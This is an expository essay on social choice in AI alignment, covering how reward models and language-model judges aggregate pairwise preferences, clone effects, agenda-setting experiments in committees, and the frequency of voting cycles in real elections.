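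The reward model trained on pairs almost always gave GPT-4's responses the higher score, and it predicted the simulated annotator's choice in about 70% of the test pairs. The reward model trained on sets of four tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher, and its accuracy was below 50%. The constant-ratio rule predicts this reversal because three GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

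Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a choice from a longer list into several pairwise results might be more robust, though they warn that it may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotators report. Suppose they see one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses to each of 100 queries and name only their favourite, choosing GPT-3.5 for 30 queries and GPT-4 for 70. If developers record each favourite as beating the other three responses, GPT-3.5 gets 90 wins over GPT-4. GPT-4 gets only 70 wins over GPT-3.5, because its other 140 wins are over other GPT-4 responses. GPT-3.5 wins 56% of the comparisons between the two models, so the reversal remains.

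Full rankings solve this particular problem. Annotators who want information rank all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 response, which gives GPT-4 210 wins to 90. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers often convert rankings into pairwise labels, as they did for InstructGPT. A program that records only which of several suggestions a user picked does not have the full ranking. Xu and colleagues mention one example, software that suggests replies to customer-service agents and learns from the ones they select.

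They note that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. But some other methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences, and it treats the probability the model gives each message as a measure of that message's popularity. Suppose there are two kinds of message and 60% of people prefer the first. The method then trains the model to make each message of the first kind one and a half times as likely as each message of the second. With ten messages of each kind, the model produces the first kind 60% of the time, as intended. With ten of the first kind and 100 of the second, it produces the first kind only 13% of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration, another training method, has the same weakness.

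Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in many more ways than one that takes ten. They did not test this prediction on actual language models.

### Clones in pairwise data

Adding exact copies of an answer cannot reverse the ranking from an ordinary pairwise fit if there are only two kinds of answer and people are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Each copy wins half its comparisons with others of its kind, and the more popular kind still has the higher average win rate. With three or more kinds of answer, copies can change the winner.

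Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three groups of annotators: 40% rank the options A, B, C; 30% rank them C, A, B; and 30% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model in which each option is ten times as strong as the next one down. Pooling the groups gives a cycle in which A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The table shows the Borda scores before and after adding an exact copy of C.

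| Option | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 46% | 47% |

B takes first place from A because B does well against C, and the copy makes C count twice. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The example also shows that every annotator can follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even when the group does not.

Developers can merge exact copies of an answer and pool their data. Near copies, such as two answers that differ by one synonym, are harder because someone has to decide how similar answers must be before they are merged. Procaccia and colleagues define a condition that needs no such cut-off. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if the change in fitted rewards from adding an answer can be made arbitrarily small by making that answer similar enough to an existing one. The condition assumes enough comparisons for the observed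 win rates to match the true ones. The standard fit fails it because adding even an exact copy can change the winner.

Their alternative, the *weighted* fit, gives less weight to answers that resemble others. Each answer is a point in a space of features, and its weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list. The weight of a comparison is the product of the two answers' weights. For example, if the space is a square and the answers are at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth answer is added close to the third, those two share a weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

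The weighted fit ranks answers by their weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues proved that it is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change gradually with the features. In the example with A, B and C, the two copies of C would share its original weight and A would stay in first place. But the method does not help in the colour example. If red, green and blue are equally distinct, they have equal weights and red still beats blue.

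To compare the two methods, Procaccia and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write short descriptions of Paris focused on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of annotator. The most common type, at 40%, strongly liked romance and had a mild interest in art and very little in food. The other two types made up 30% each. One preferred food, then romance, then art, and the other preferred art, then food, then romance. Each of the two datasets contained 1,000 comparisons. The second also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near copies of the ones about food.

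Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. The three-group example predicts this change, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. Under the weighted fit, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. All results are averages over 20 training runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain them.

The test also went beyond the theorem's assumptions, because each description appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in practice, and the reward model had to generalize from similar texts. However, Procaccia and colleagues chose both the annotators and the topics to produce the problem. They caution that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such separate groups, and that the case study does not show how common harmful clones are in real datasets.

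The weighted fit also requires developers to define the space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues show that their method approximates the standard fit to comparisons among all possible answers, with each listed answer standing in for its neighbours. They tried two definitions of the space in the Paris study, one of them limited to points near the observed answers, and the weighted fit withstood the added clones under both. In general, though, the definition affects the weights and can affect the ranking. Copying an answer no longer gives it or its rivals an advantage, but defining the space still carries some of the influence that drawing up the list used to have.

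### Following the majority

Several researchers have asked when reward models respect majorities. One property they study is *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking. Another is *Pareto optimality*, which requires that if everyone prefers X to Y, X gets a higher reward. In the colour example, the standard fit violates pairwise majority consistency because it doesn't produce the majority ranking of blue, red, green. It satisfies Pareto optimality if every option has its own freely adjustable score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, because an option that everyone prefers to another must have the higher Borda score.

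In 2024, Ge and colleagues studied *linear* reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Training such a model cannot change one answer's score without also changing the scores of others that share its features. Ge and colleagues found that the standard fit can then violate both properties, so a linear model can rank Y above X even though every annotator prefers X.

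In response, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) kept the Bradley–Terry penalty but changed the weights of the comparisons, and showed that suitable weights can guarantee both properties. In the colour example, weights can restore a majority. If comparisons between red and blue count exactly twice as much as the others, red and blue tie, and with any greater weight, blue comes first. Counting some pairs more than others, which makes an uneven comparison plan harmful, can therefore also repair a ranking, provided that the weights come from a rule fixed in advance and not from someone who wants a particular answer to win.

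However, no choice of weights can recover people's average reward. Suppose X beats Y one time in three. Everyone might slightly prefer Y, or half the people might like Y enormously more and always choose it, while the other half slightly prefer X and choose it two times in three. Both cases produce the same pairwise choices, but in the second the average difference in reward can be arbitrarily large. Procaccia and colleagues use this to prove that every method based on such data can be arbitrarily far from the average, even with unlimited comparisons.

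Xiao and colleagues reached a more reassuring result in 2025. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarizes it as showing that reward learning does satisfy pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The simplest case, with exactly one label per pair, shows how this can happen. An option that wins all its comparisons has a Borda score of 100%, so it comes first. If the labels contain no cycle, Borda scores also reproduce the ranking the labels imply. Red could no longer overtake blue by beating green by a larger margin, because one label cannot record a margin.

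But here the majority on each pair is just one person's label. If the developers pick one of the five people at random for each pair of colours, and may pick the same person more than once, blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. Red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle. The reward model is consistent with the labels in its data, but those labels are a small sample of the group's opinions. Collecting more labels per pair would represent the group better and bring back the conflict between Borda scores and majorities.

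### What counts as a separate answer

The theorems usually take the list of answers as given. In practice, a reward model scores each answer from its *representation*, the numbers that a language model encodes the text as. Two answers with the same representation must get the same reward, so, as Dong and colleagues point out, the representation helps determine which options the model can tell apart.

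They illustrate this with a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next two times out of three. If the representation cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, the model has to treat a 2-to-1 preference as an even contest. If it distinguishes all three, that problem disappears, but no set of scores can match the resulting cycle. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess error, measured against perfect knowledge of the pairwise percentages, into *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences onto a single scale.

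They tested this on artificial preferences and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, using pretrained language models to represent the real items. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

If a richer representation contains everything in the coarser one, it cannot raise the lowest total error a reward model can achieve, because the model can ignore the extra detail and use the old scores. In the three-answer example, the best-fitting model predicts 50% for every pair under both representations, and the total error is the same. Any increase in the total must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting. The better-supported finding is that error can move from one part to the other, so a model that looks free of cycles may just have a representation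 too coarse to reveal them.

Dong and colleagues also considered whether training the representation and the reward together would automatically find a good balance. In their analysis, each round shifts the mix of answers toward those with high rewards, but neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only if every answer still in use has the same reward, in which case the reward can't help choose between them.

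### Choosing pairs to save effort

Cost also affects which comparison plans developers choose. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared several plans in simulations with 100 items. Each item had a true value, and its chance of winning a comparison depended on the difference between the two items' values, with some ties. They measured how closely the estimated values correlated with the true ones.

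A round robin takes 4,950 comparisons, and scoring items by their wins in it reached a correlation of about 0.96. With about 550 comparisons of random pairs, fitting a Bradley–Terry model did better than counting wins. Only the plans that used a Swiss system throughout consistently beat that Bradley–Terry fit. The best of these, Swiss InfoGain, looks for pairs whose result is hardest to predict. It measures this by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is largest when p is one half and close to zero for a lopsided pair.

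When Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos increased the budget, a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain, and repeated round robins needed more than 15,000. The size of Swiss InfoGain's advantage is uncertain because they give inconsistent figures for its own budget. They report about 550 comparisons in one experiment and an average of fewer than 2,500 in the other. Their calculated savings, 83% and 86%, match the larger figure.

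Their simulation also assumes a single true order, so its preferences cannot form a lasting cycle and a better plan only reaches the right answer sooner. When people disagree, concentrating on close contests can change which option comes first. In the colour example, it could help the majority's choice, because blue moves ahead of red once annotators compare those two more than twice as often as the other pairs. In a cycle where each option beats the next 60% of the time, there is no right answer, and chance results in the early rounds would influence which pair got the extra comparisons and therefore which option came first.

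## Experiments with people and the record of real votes

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, the economist who defined path independence, designed an agenda to favour one option in a vote at their flying club. They did this deliberately, whereas comparison plans for reward models usually favour one answer by accident.

### The flying club

The club was choosing a new fleet of aircraft. Plott and Levine recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

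The linear plan was impractical because choosing among 300 fleets would take 299 votes. Voting on features of the fleet, such as how many planes to buy, is much faster. If each answer rules out half of the remaining fleets, nine questions are enough. But different questions, or the same questions in another order, can lead to a different fleet. The club asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly procedure.

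Levine and Plott had a favourite fleet and designed the procedure to produce it. According to Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, they drew on discussions at earlier meetings and on knowing people personally to form a rough idea of what the other members wanted. They then used a model of how people vote on groups of options to find a series of questions that should lead to their preferred fleet. The club chose that fleet.

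After the decision, they sent the members a questionnaire to learn more about their preferences. One of the other fleets was a Condorcet winner and would have won under the linear plan if members had voted sincerely. It could lose because members were voting on groups of fleets and had no good way to tell what outcome each group would lead to.

This is a single case, and nobody reran the meeting with different questions. Levine and Plott belonged to the club, so they may have influenced opinions as well as the agenda. The members also answered the questionnaire after they knew the result. If people come to like a decision more after making it, the answers understate support for the fleet that lost, though some members may have used the questionnaire to complain.

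### Three ways to vote on a group of options

Sincere voting is easy to define when people choose between two single options, but not when they choose between two groups of options. In an example from Palfrey, three economists choose among four restaurants, which are either cheap or expensive and either Italian or American. They vote first on price and then on food. Someone who likes the expensive Italian restaurant best and the expensive American one least has no obvious sincere vote on price.

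Plott and Levine assumed that people use one of three rules to compare groups of options. A *sincere* voter compares the best option in each group, a voter who *avoids the worst* compares the worst option in each, and an *average-value* voter compares the average payoffs. Suppose a voter will receive $8 if the committee chooses A, $6 for C, $5 for D, $4 for E and $1 for B. The table shows this voter's comparison under two possible opening questions.

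| Rule | A or B, against C, D or E | A or C, against B, D or E |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | $8 against $6: votes for A's group | $8 against $5: votes for A's group |
| Avoid the worst | $1 against $4: votes against A's group | $6 against $1: votes for A's group |
| Average value | $4.50 against $5: votes against A's group | $7 against $3.33: votes for A's group |

A is this voter's favourite under both agendas. Yet the agenda writer can turn two of the three kinds of voter away from A by grouping it with B. The average-value rule depends on the amounts, not just the ranking. If A paid $10, its group with B would average $5.50, and an average-value voter would support it.

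The model treats each person's rule as partly random, with some share of the population following each rule. Someone who knows those shares and has a rough idea of everyone's preferences can estimate how a committee will vote on any question, then look for a series of questions that leads to a chosen result.

### The laboratory committees

Plott and Levine tested the model on 21-person committees that each chose one of five options. Members were paid according to the option their committee chose, and the amounts differed between members. The experimenters therefore knew everyone's preferences exactly, unlike at the flying club. A was the Condorcet winner, and E lost to every other option. The other three formed a cycle in which B beat C, C beat D, and D beat B.

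Members knew only their own payoffs. They could discuss the options and describe their preferences in general terms, but an assistant who chaired the meeting stopped them from naming amounts, making threats or promising side payments. They also could not take straw votes on later questions.

In one agenda, the committee first chose between "A or B" and "C, D or E". If it chose the second group, it voted on C against "D or E" and then, if C lost, on D against E. Members who had full information and looked ahead would choose A, the Condorcet winner, under this and every other agenda in the experiment.

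Plott and Levine estimated the shares of the three rules from pilot committees and then designed new agendas, most of them meant to produce something other than A. The committees chose what the model predicted under every agenda but one, where the committee chose A. That committee was also the only one the experimenters had allowed to take a straw vote on a later question, which gave members much of the information they would need to look ahead. One committee is weak evidence that the information made the difference, but later experiments tested the idea properly.

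The model also tended to underestimate the margins of victory, so it described individual votes less accurately than it predicted winners. Palfrey argues that the results do not refute the theory of sophisticated voting, because the theory requires voters to know one another's preferences. A voter who has no idea how the next vote will go has little choice but to use a rule of thumb.

The experiments make it less likely that the flying club result was luck, because the same method worked repeatedly in committees whose preferences were known. But laboratory committees are easier to influence than most real ones. Their members were new to the procedure, voted once, and had no party leaders or experienced colleagues to tell them what outcome a question would lead to.

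### When voters know more

Palfrey counts only three later experiments on strategic voting under fixed two-way agendas. In *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, Herzberg and Wilson (1988) made looking ahead as simple as they could. Each committee had one human member and four computerized ones. The human knew how the computers ranked the options and that they would vote sincerely at every stage. The committees followed the linear plan with four, six or eight options.

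Sincere outcomes were more common than strategic ones at all three lengths. Strategic outcomes were most common with six options, not four, even though a longer agenda should make looking ahead harder. Longer agendas produced more results that fit neither theory. Participants could practise without pay as often as they liked, and those who practised more were no more likely to vote strategically. A weakness of the design is that telling participants that the computers vote sincerely may suggest that they should too.

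In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) used only human voters and let them repeat the decision. Each of the eight sessions had nine participants and ten meetings. Three participants ranked the options A, C, B; three ranked them C, B, A; and three ranked them B, A, C. The committee voted on A against C, then on the winner against B.

If everyone votes sincerely, A beats C by six votes to three and then loses to B by the same margin, which is the worst result for those who rank A first. If those voters look ahead, they vote for C at the start, and C wins both votes by six to three. All three of Plott and Levine's rules predict sincere voting here, so the experiment can distinguish rules of thumb from foresight more clearly than the earlier committees could.

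At the first meeting of each session, none of the 24 people with a reason to vote strategically did so, but many learned to at later meetings. In five sessions, Eckel and Holt left everyone's preferences unchanged until the committee reached the strategic outcome. These sessions contained ten runs of two or more meetings with the same preferences, and every run ended with C. It made no difference whether members knew how many people held each ranking.

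In the other sessions, preferences were reassigned among participants at every meeting. Committees reached C only when they had been told how many people held each ranking, and fewer individuals voted strategically. Experience of the same situation therefore helped more than information did. Even under the favourable conditions, some participants never learned to vote strategically. Eckel and Holt changed the preferences as soon as a committee reached C, so the experiment cannot show whether the committee would have kept choosing it.

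The agenda that gets a chair's preferred result depends on whether the voters look ahead. A chair who wants C can get it from beginners by putting C last, and from voters who look ahead by putting B last. Putting B last with beginners produces B, and putting C last with voters who look ahead produces A. A parliament that deals with similar bills every year probably resembles Eckel and Holt's later meetings more than their first, because its members get practice that a club replacing its fleet once a decade does not.

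### Committees that write their own agendas

Other experiments let the members make the proposals. If there is no Condorcet winner in a space of policies, some sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other (the McKelvey–Schofield theorem). Palfrey reports a 1978 experiment in which Morris Fiorina and Plott ran 65 five-person committees to see where they would end up. The members chose a point from a grid on a blackboard, and each person's payment fell as the chosen point moved away from their ideal. Each committee started from a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose a change or a vote to adjourn, and a majority decided.

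Two of the three sets of preferences had a Condorcet winner. Of the 50 committees with those preferences, ten chose exactly the winning point, and the other choices tended to cluster around it. For the third set, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point a short way, just enough to leave no Condorcet winner. The choices stayed about as concentrated as before, although many theorists at the time took the theorem to mean that anything could happen in such a case.

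These committees had almost balanced preferences by design, so their results cannot show what happens when preferences are far from balanced. But they are direct evidence that a small change in preferences does not necessarily make a committee's choices wander.

Committees do not always choose a Condorcet winner, even when they can discuss the options freely. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave ten three-person committees a Condorcet winner and a fair option, which paid everyone reasonably well. Eight chose the fair option. The members may have cared about fairness, but Palfrey also reports Salant and Goodstein's explanation that people may not bother to form a majority for a small gain, so an option can survive even if a majority would earn slightly more from another. Salant and Goodstein used their own experiment to estimate how large the gain must be. With that threshold, Eavey and Miller's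 committees had exactly two stable outcomes, the Condorcet winner and the fair option.

Giving one member control over proposals changes the result, though by less than theory predicts. Suppose a committee is setting a budget, its median member wants 10, and the budget will be zero if the proposal fails. Members like a budget less the further it is from their ideal. A chair who wants as much as possible and can make only one proposal should ask for 20, because the median member likes 20 as much as zero. When Eavey and Miller ran experiments with such committees, the chairs got more than the median member wanted but left the others considerably better off than the theory implies.

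Chairs who could make only one offer did no better than those who could try again. Eavey and Miller allowed plenty of haggling, and their participants were new to the game. Palfrey compares the results with those of the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. Proposers in that game also ask for less than they could in theory get, partly because people refuse offers they consider too low.

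Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, describe experiments in which a designer used subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to steer a group toward the designer's preferred result. Theory predicted the groups' choices accurately. The participants thought the procedure was fair, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody arranged the outcome.

### Agendas for a single chooser

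Companies try to influence which products people compare. In Hauser's example of photocopier makers, Pitney-Bowes advertised its machines against those of Savin and Xerox, and Savin advertised against Xerox, while Xerox used its advertising to discourage such comparisons. A seller can suggest an agenda this way but cannot enforce it, and Hauser leaves open whether shoppers follow the suggestion.

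Part of the evidence comes from tests of the choice models behind Hauser's theorems. Tversky found that elimination by aspects explained people's choices among gambles, dot patterns and students' test scores. Tversky and Sattath then applied their preference trees to choices among celebrities, political parties, academic subjects and shades of grey, and Hauser considers the model's validity demonstrated. We can use a tree that fits free choices to predict which groupings should be harmless, but not how people respond when somebody imposes a grouping that cuts across the tree. Kahn and colleagues studied choices made under constraints in their experiments of 1987, the year after Hauser's article appeared.

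The predicted effects vary widely in size. In the earlier example with a Buick and two Hondas, grouping the Buick with one Honda should lower the Buick's share from 48% to 37%. An experimenter would need about 330 buyers under each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence against the effect. The television example, where the weakest set rises from 0.1% to 12.5%, would need far fewer people, but its weights are extreme and do not come from real shoppers.

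People also depart from a stable ranking for reasons unrelated to the order of comparisons. In *Categorize Then Choose*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) had people choose from different lists and found that *menu effects* explained more of their irrationality than cycles did. A menu effect occurs when someone's choice from a longer list does not follow from their choices between pairs, as when a diner orders the second-cheapest wine on the list.

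### How often cycles appear in real ballots

With ranked ballots, researchers can compute every pairwise result after an election, even if the official count never used those results. *BallotRank* (2026) does this for several large collections.

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
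| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 2 of the American elections and 14 of the Scottish ones had no Condorcet winner. In Lehtinen's simulations with six options and random rankings, 30% of elections had none. The numbers of candidates differ, so the comparison is rough, but voters in public elections clearly do not rank candidates at random. Many probably judge candidates by party or along a common political scale, and a common scale rules out cycles.

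The online polls look much more prone to cycles, but a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. If only two people vote and they have different favourites, the favourites tie and no option beats every rival, yet there is no cycle. The polls vary widely in the number of voters and options, and ties are more likely when few people vote. The 26% of polls without a Condorcet winner is therefore an upper limit on the share with a cycle at the top, which could be much lower.

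In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reconstructed majority preferences from national election surveys in the United States, France and Germany. As in the public elections, they found almost no cycles. Respondents in such surveys often rate candidates instead of ranking them, so researchers must decide how large a difference in ratings counts as a preference.

Ballots and surveys omit options that somebody removed earlier. Parties choose their candidates before the election, so a cycle among the people who sought a nomination would not appear in either source. The figures also provide little evidence about legislatures, where a member who is about to lose can write a new amendment to split the majority.

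A Condorcet winner can lose even when there is no cycle. *BallotRank* examines two American elections in which the official method, *instant-runoff voting*, did not elect the Condorcet winner. This method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. A compromise candidate who is many voters' second choice can therefore be eliminated before facing the rivals they would beat one-on-one.

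### Riker, Mackie and the missing votes

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles had affected major decisions in American history, and that politicians facing defeat had sometimes created them by raising a new issue. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that the evidence did not support Riker's claims of cycles.

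In 1956, the House of Representatives considered a bill to provide federal money for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. In recorded votes, the House chose the amended bill over the original and then chose no bill over the amended one. It never voted between the original bill and no bill, but Riker argued that the original would have won, which would complete a cycle.

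The two recorded votes settle the missing comparison for only some of the members, even if everyone voted sincerely.

| Vote on the amendment | Vote on the amended bill | Original bill or no bill? |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | Unknown |
| For | Against | Prefers no bill |
| Against | For | Prefers the original bill |
| Against | Against | Unknown |

A member who voted for the amendment and then against the bill preferred no bill to the amended one, and the amended one to the original. But a southern Democrat who voted against both might have supported federal aid without Powell's condition, or might have opposed it altogether. A member who voted for both might have accepted the original bill as second best, or might have refused to pay for segregated schools. Historians have to infer these missing preferences from speeches, other votes and knowledge of the members' districts. Mackie believes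 the original bill would have failed too, which would make no bill the Condorcet winner.

Strategic voting also makes the record harder to interpret. Riker suspected that some Republicans who opposed federal aid supported the amendment to sink the bill. A member who liked the amended bill least could vote for the amendment and then against the bill, leaving the same record as a sincere supporter of Powell's condition. If enough members did this, a majority may really have preferred the original bill to the amended one. The original could then have been a Condorcet winner that its opponents defeated, again without a cycle.

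Riker's account of the 1860 presidential election depends on even more inference. Each voter chose one of four candidates, so Riker had to estimate how each candidate's supporters ranked the other three. His estimates produced a cycle among Lincoln, Douglas and Bell. Mackie made different estimates and found no cycle.

Mackie has a stronger argument than Riker about how much these cases can prove. A cycle that depends on a vote nobody took is a hypothesis, and the scarcity of cycles in ranked ballots gives some reason to doubt it. But the gaps in the record that weaken Riker's claims of cycles also make it hard to prove that a particular case had no cycle.

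The absence of cycles would not show that agendas had little influence. The flying club had a Condorcet winner, and a well-chosen series of questions still defeated it. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that the agenda has more influence on results in Congress, even when members vote strategically, once the theory covers every kind of agenda in common parliamentary use and not only the amendment procedure.

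## Experiments on whether language-model judges contradict themselves

The House of 1956 never chose between the original school bill and no bill, and that vote can no longer be held. With a language-model judge, researchers can run every missing comparison and repeat it with the two answers in the opposite order. They can then measure how often the judge's verdicts form cycles and test different explanations for those cycles.

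### Three measures of inconsistency

The simplest measure is the percentage of all sets of three options that are *cyclic triples*, meaning that their three pairwise verdicts form a cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles. On a long list, the maximum possible rate is barely above 25%, so a rate of 5% is about a fifth of the maximum.

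*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that Kendall and Smith published in 1940. Suppose a judge compares five answers and reaches these verdicts.

| Answer | Beats | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B | 1 | 0 |

In a consistent triple, exactly one answer beats both others, and in a cycle none does. An answer with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The last column adds up to 8 out of 10 triples, so the other two (B, C, E and B, D, E) are cycles. Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is

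ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

For an odd number N of options, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is N(N² − 1)/24. This is 5 for five answers, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If only the verdict between B and E were reversed, the judge's choices would match the ranking A, B, C, D, E and ζ would be 1. On a long list, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic, so a judge that picks winners by coin toss scores about 0.

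Both measures record only which option won each comparison. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also uses how often each option wins when the judge sees the same pair repeatedly. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. If those rates are 80% and 70%, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would violate this condition without creating a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and requires one specific rate, which is about 90% in this case.

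Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this condition because it holds for any model in which each option has one score, independent noise of the same kind is added to each score, and the option with the higher total wins.

### Cycle rates in two older judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, which ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed model, the *baseline*. They took 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and used two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order, recorded the probability that it would pick each answer, and averaged the four results.

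They looked closely at four trios of models, chosen for the gaps between them on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The table shows the share of instructions on which each judge was inconsistent.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps throughout | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
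| Top two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The higher rates, which are Xu and colleagues' main results, depend on how ties are treated. Xu and colleagues count any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and any combination of wins and ties that fits no ranking as inconsistent, such as preferring A to B but considering C equal to both. When ties are allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these fit no ranking, but only two of the 14 are cycles. Without the tie rule, both judges contradict themselves on less than 3% of instructions.

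The rule also explains why GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse in one column than in the next. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the two answers changed its preference in at least one of the three pairs. Averaging the two orders then often gives a probability near 50%, which counts as a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that the small preferences left after averaging come from other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is weak evidence of good judgment.

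GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when all three models were close in quality, because no answer then reliably beats the other two. The same pattern held across all 1,140 trios of the 20 models. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which measures cycle rates for each document, also describes cycles as ubiquitous among nearly equal options.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Averaged over all 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts produced no cycle among any three of the 20 models. Cycles on single instructions were rare, and the consistent verdicts outweighed them. Averaging over answer orders and repeated calls also helped prevent cycles. When Xu and colleagues used one call per pair, with the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

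Even without cycles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in any two rankings.

This can happen because a ranking against a baseline depends on margins of victory. Suppose A beats B 53% of the time. Against baseline X, A wins 70% and B wins 72%, while against baseline Y, A wins 60% and B wins 55%. If Y also beats X, every majority result fits the ranking A, B, Y, X, but a leaderboard puts B first if its baseline is X and A first if its baseline is Y. The judge's margins departed slightly from the Bradley–Terry model in this way. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should therefore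 also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%.

With a fixed baseline, every model is compared with only one opponent. As with the committee's three pairs in the section on reward models, the Bradley–Terry model can fit such data perfectly, so the leaderboard shows no sign of a problem. However, the 20% figure probably overstates the problem. If two nearly equal models swap places in one of the 20 rankings, neither counts as keeping its place. With 805 instructions, chance can also shift a win rate by two or three percentage points, so some swaps would occur even if the judge's preferences were perfectly transitive.

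Xu and colleagues' remedy is to run a round robin and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes. They compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The AlpacaEval figures can include a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Pairs of models in the same order as in Chatbot Arena (of 190) | With length correction |
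|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 155 | 173 |
| Round robin | 160 | 177 |

These counts follow from the rank correlations that Xu and colleagues report. With the length correction applied, replacing the baseline with a round robin raises the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%, which puts four more pairs in the same order. The round robin helped in both columns, but correcting for length helped about four times as much. The judge's bias toward long answers therefore distorted this leaderboard more than the comparison plan did.

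A round robin among 20 models takes 190 pairings, each over all the instructions, while using a fixed baseline takes 19. Xu and colleagues also designed SWIM, a method based on the Swiss system that needs fewer pairings than a round robin and adds models to the ranking one at a time. SWIM first compares a new model with a random opponent. It then refits the scores and picks the untried opponent whose score is closest to the new model's, repeating this until the new model has been compared with about log₂ N of the N models already ranked. Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings. In 2,000 trials with random selections of models, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round robin's did, and both agreed better than the fixed baseline's.

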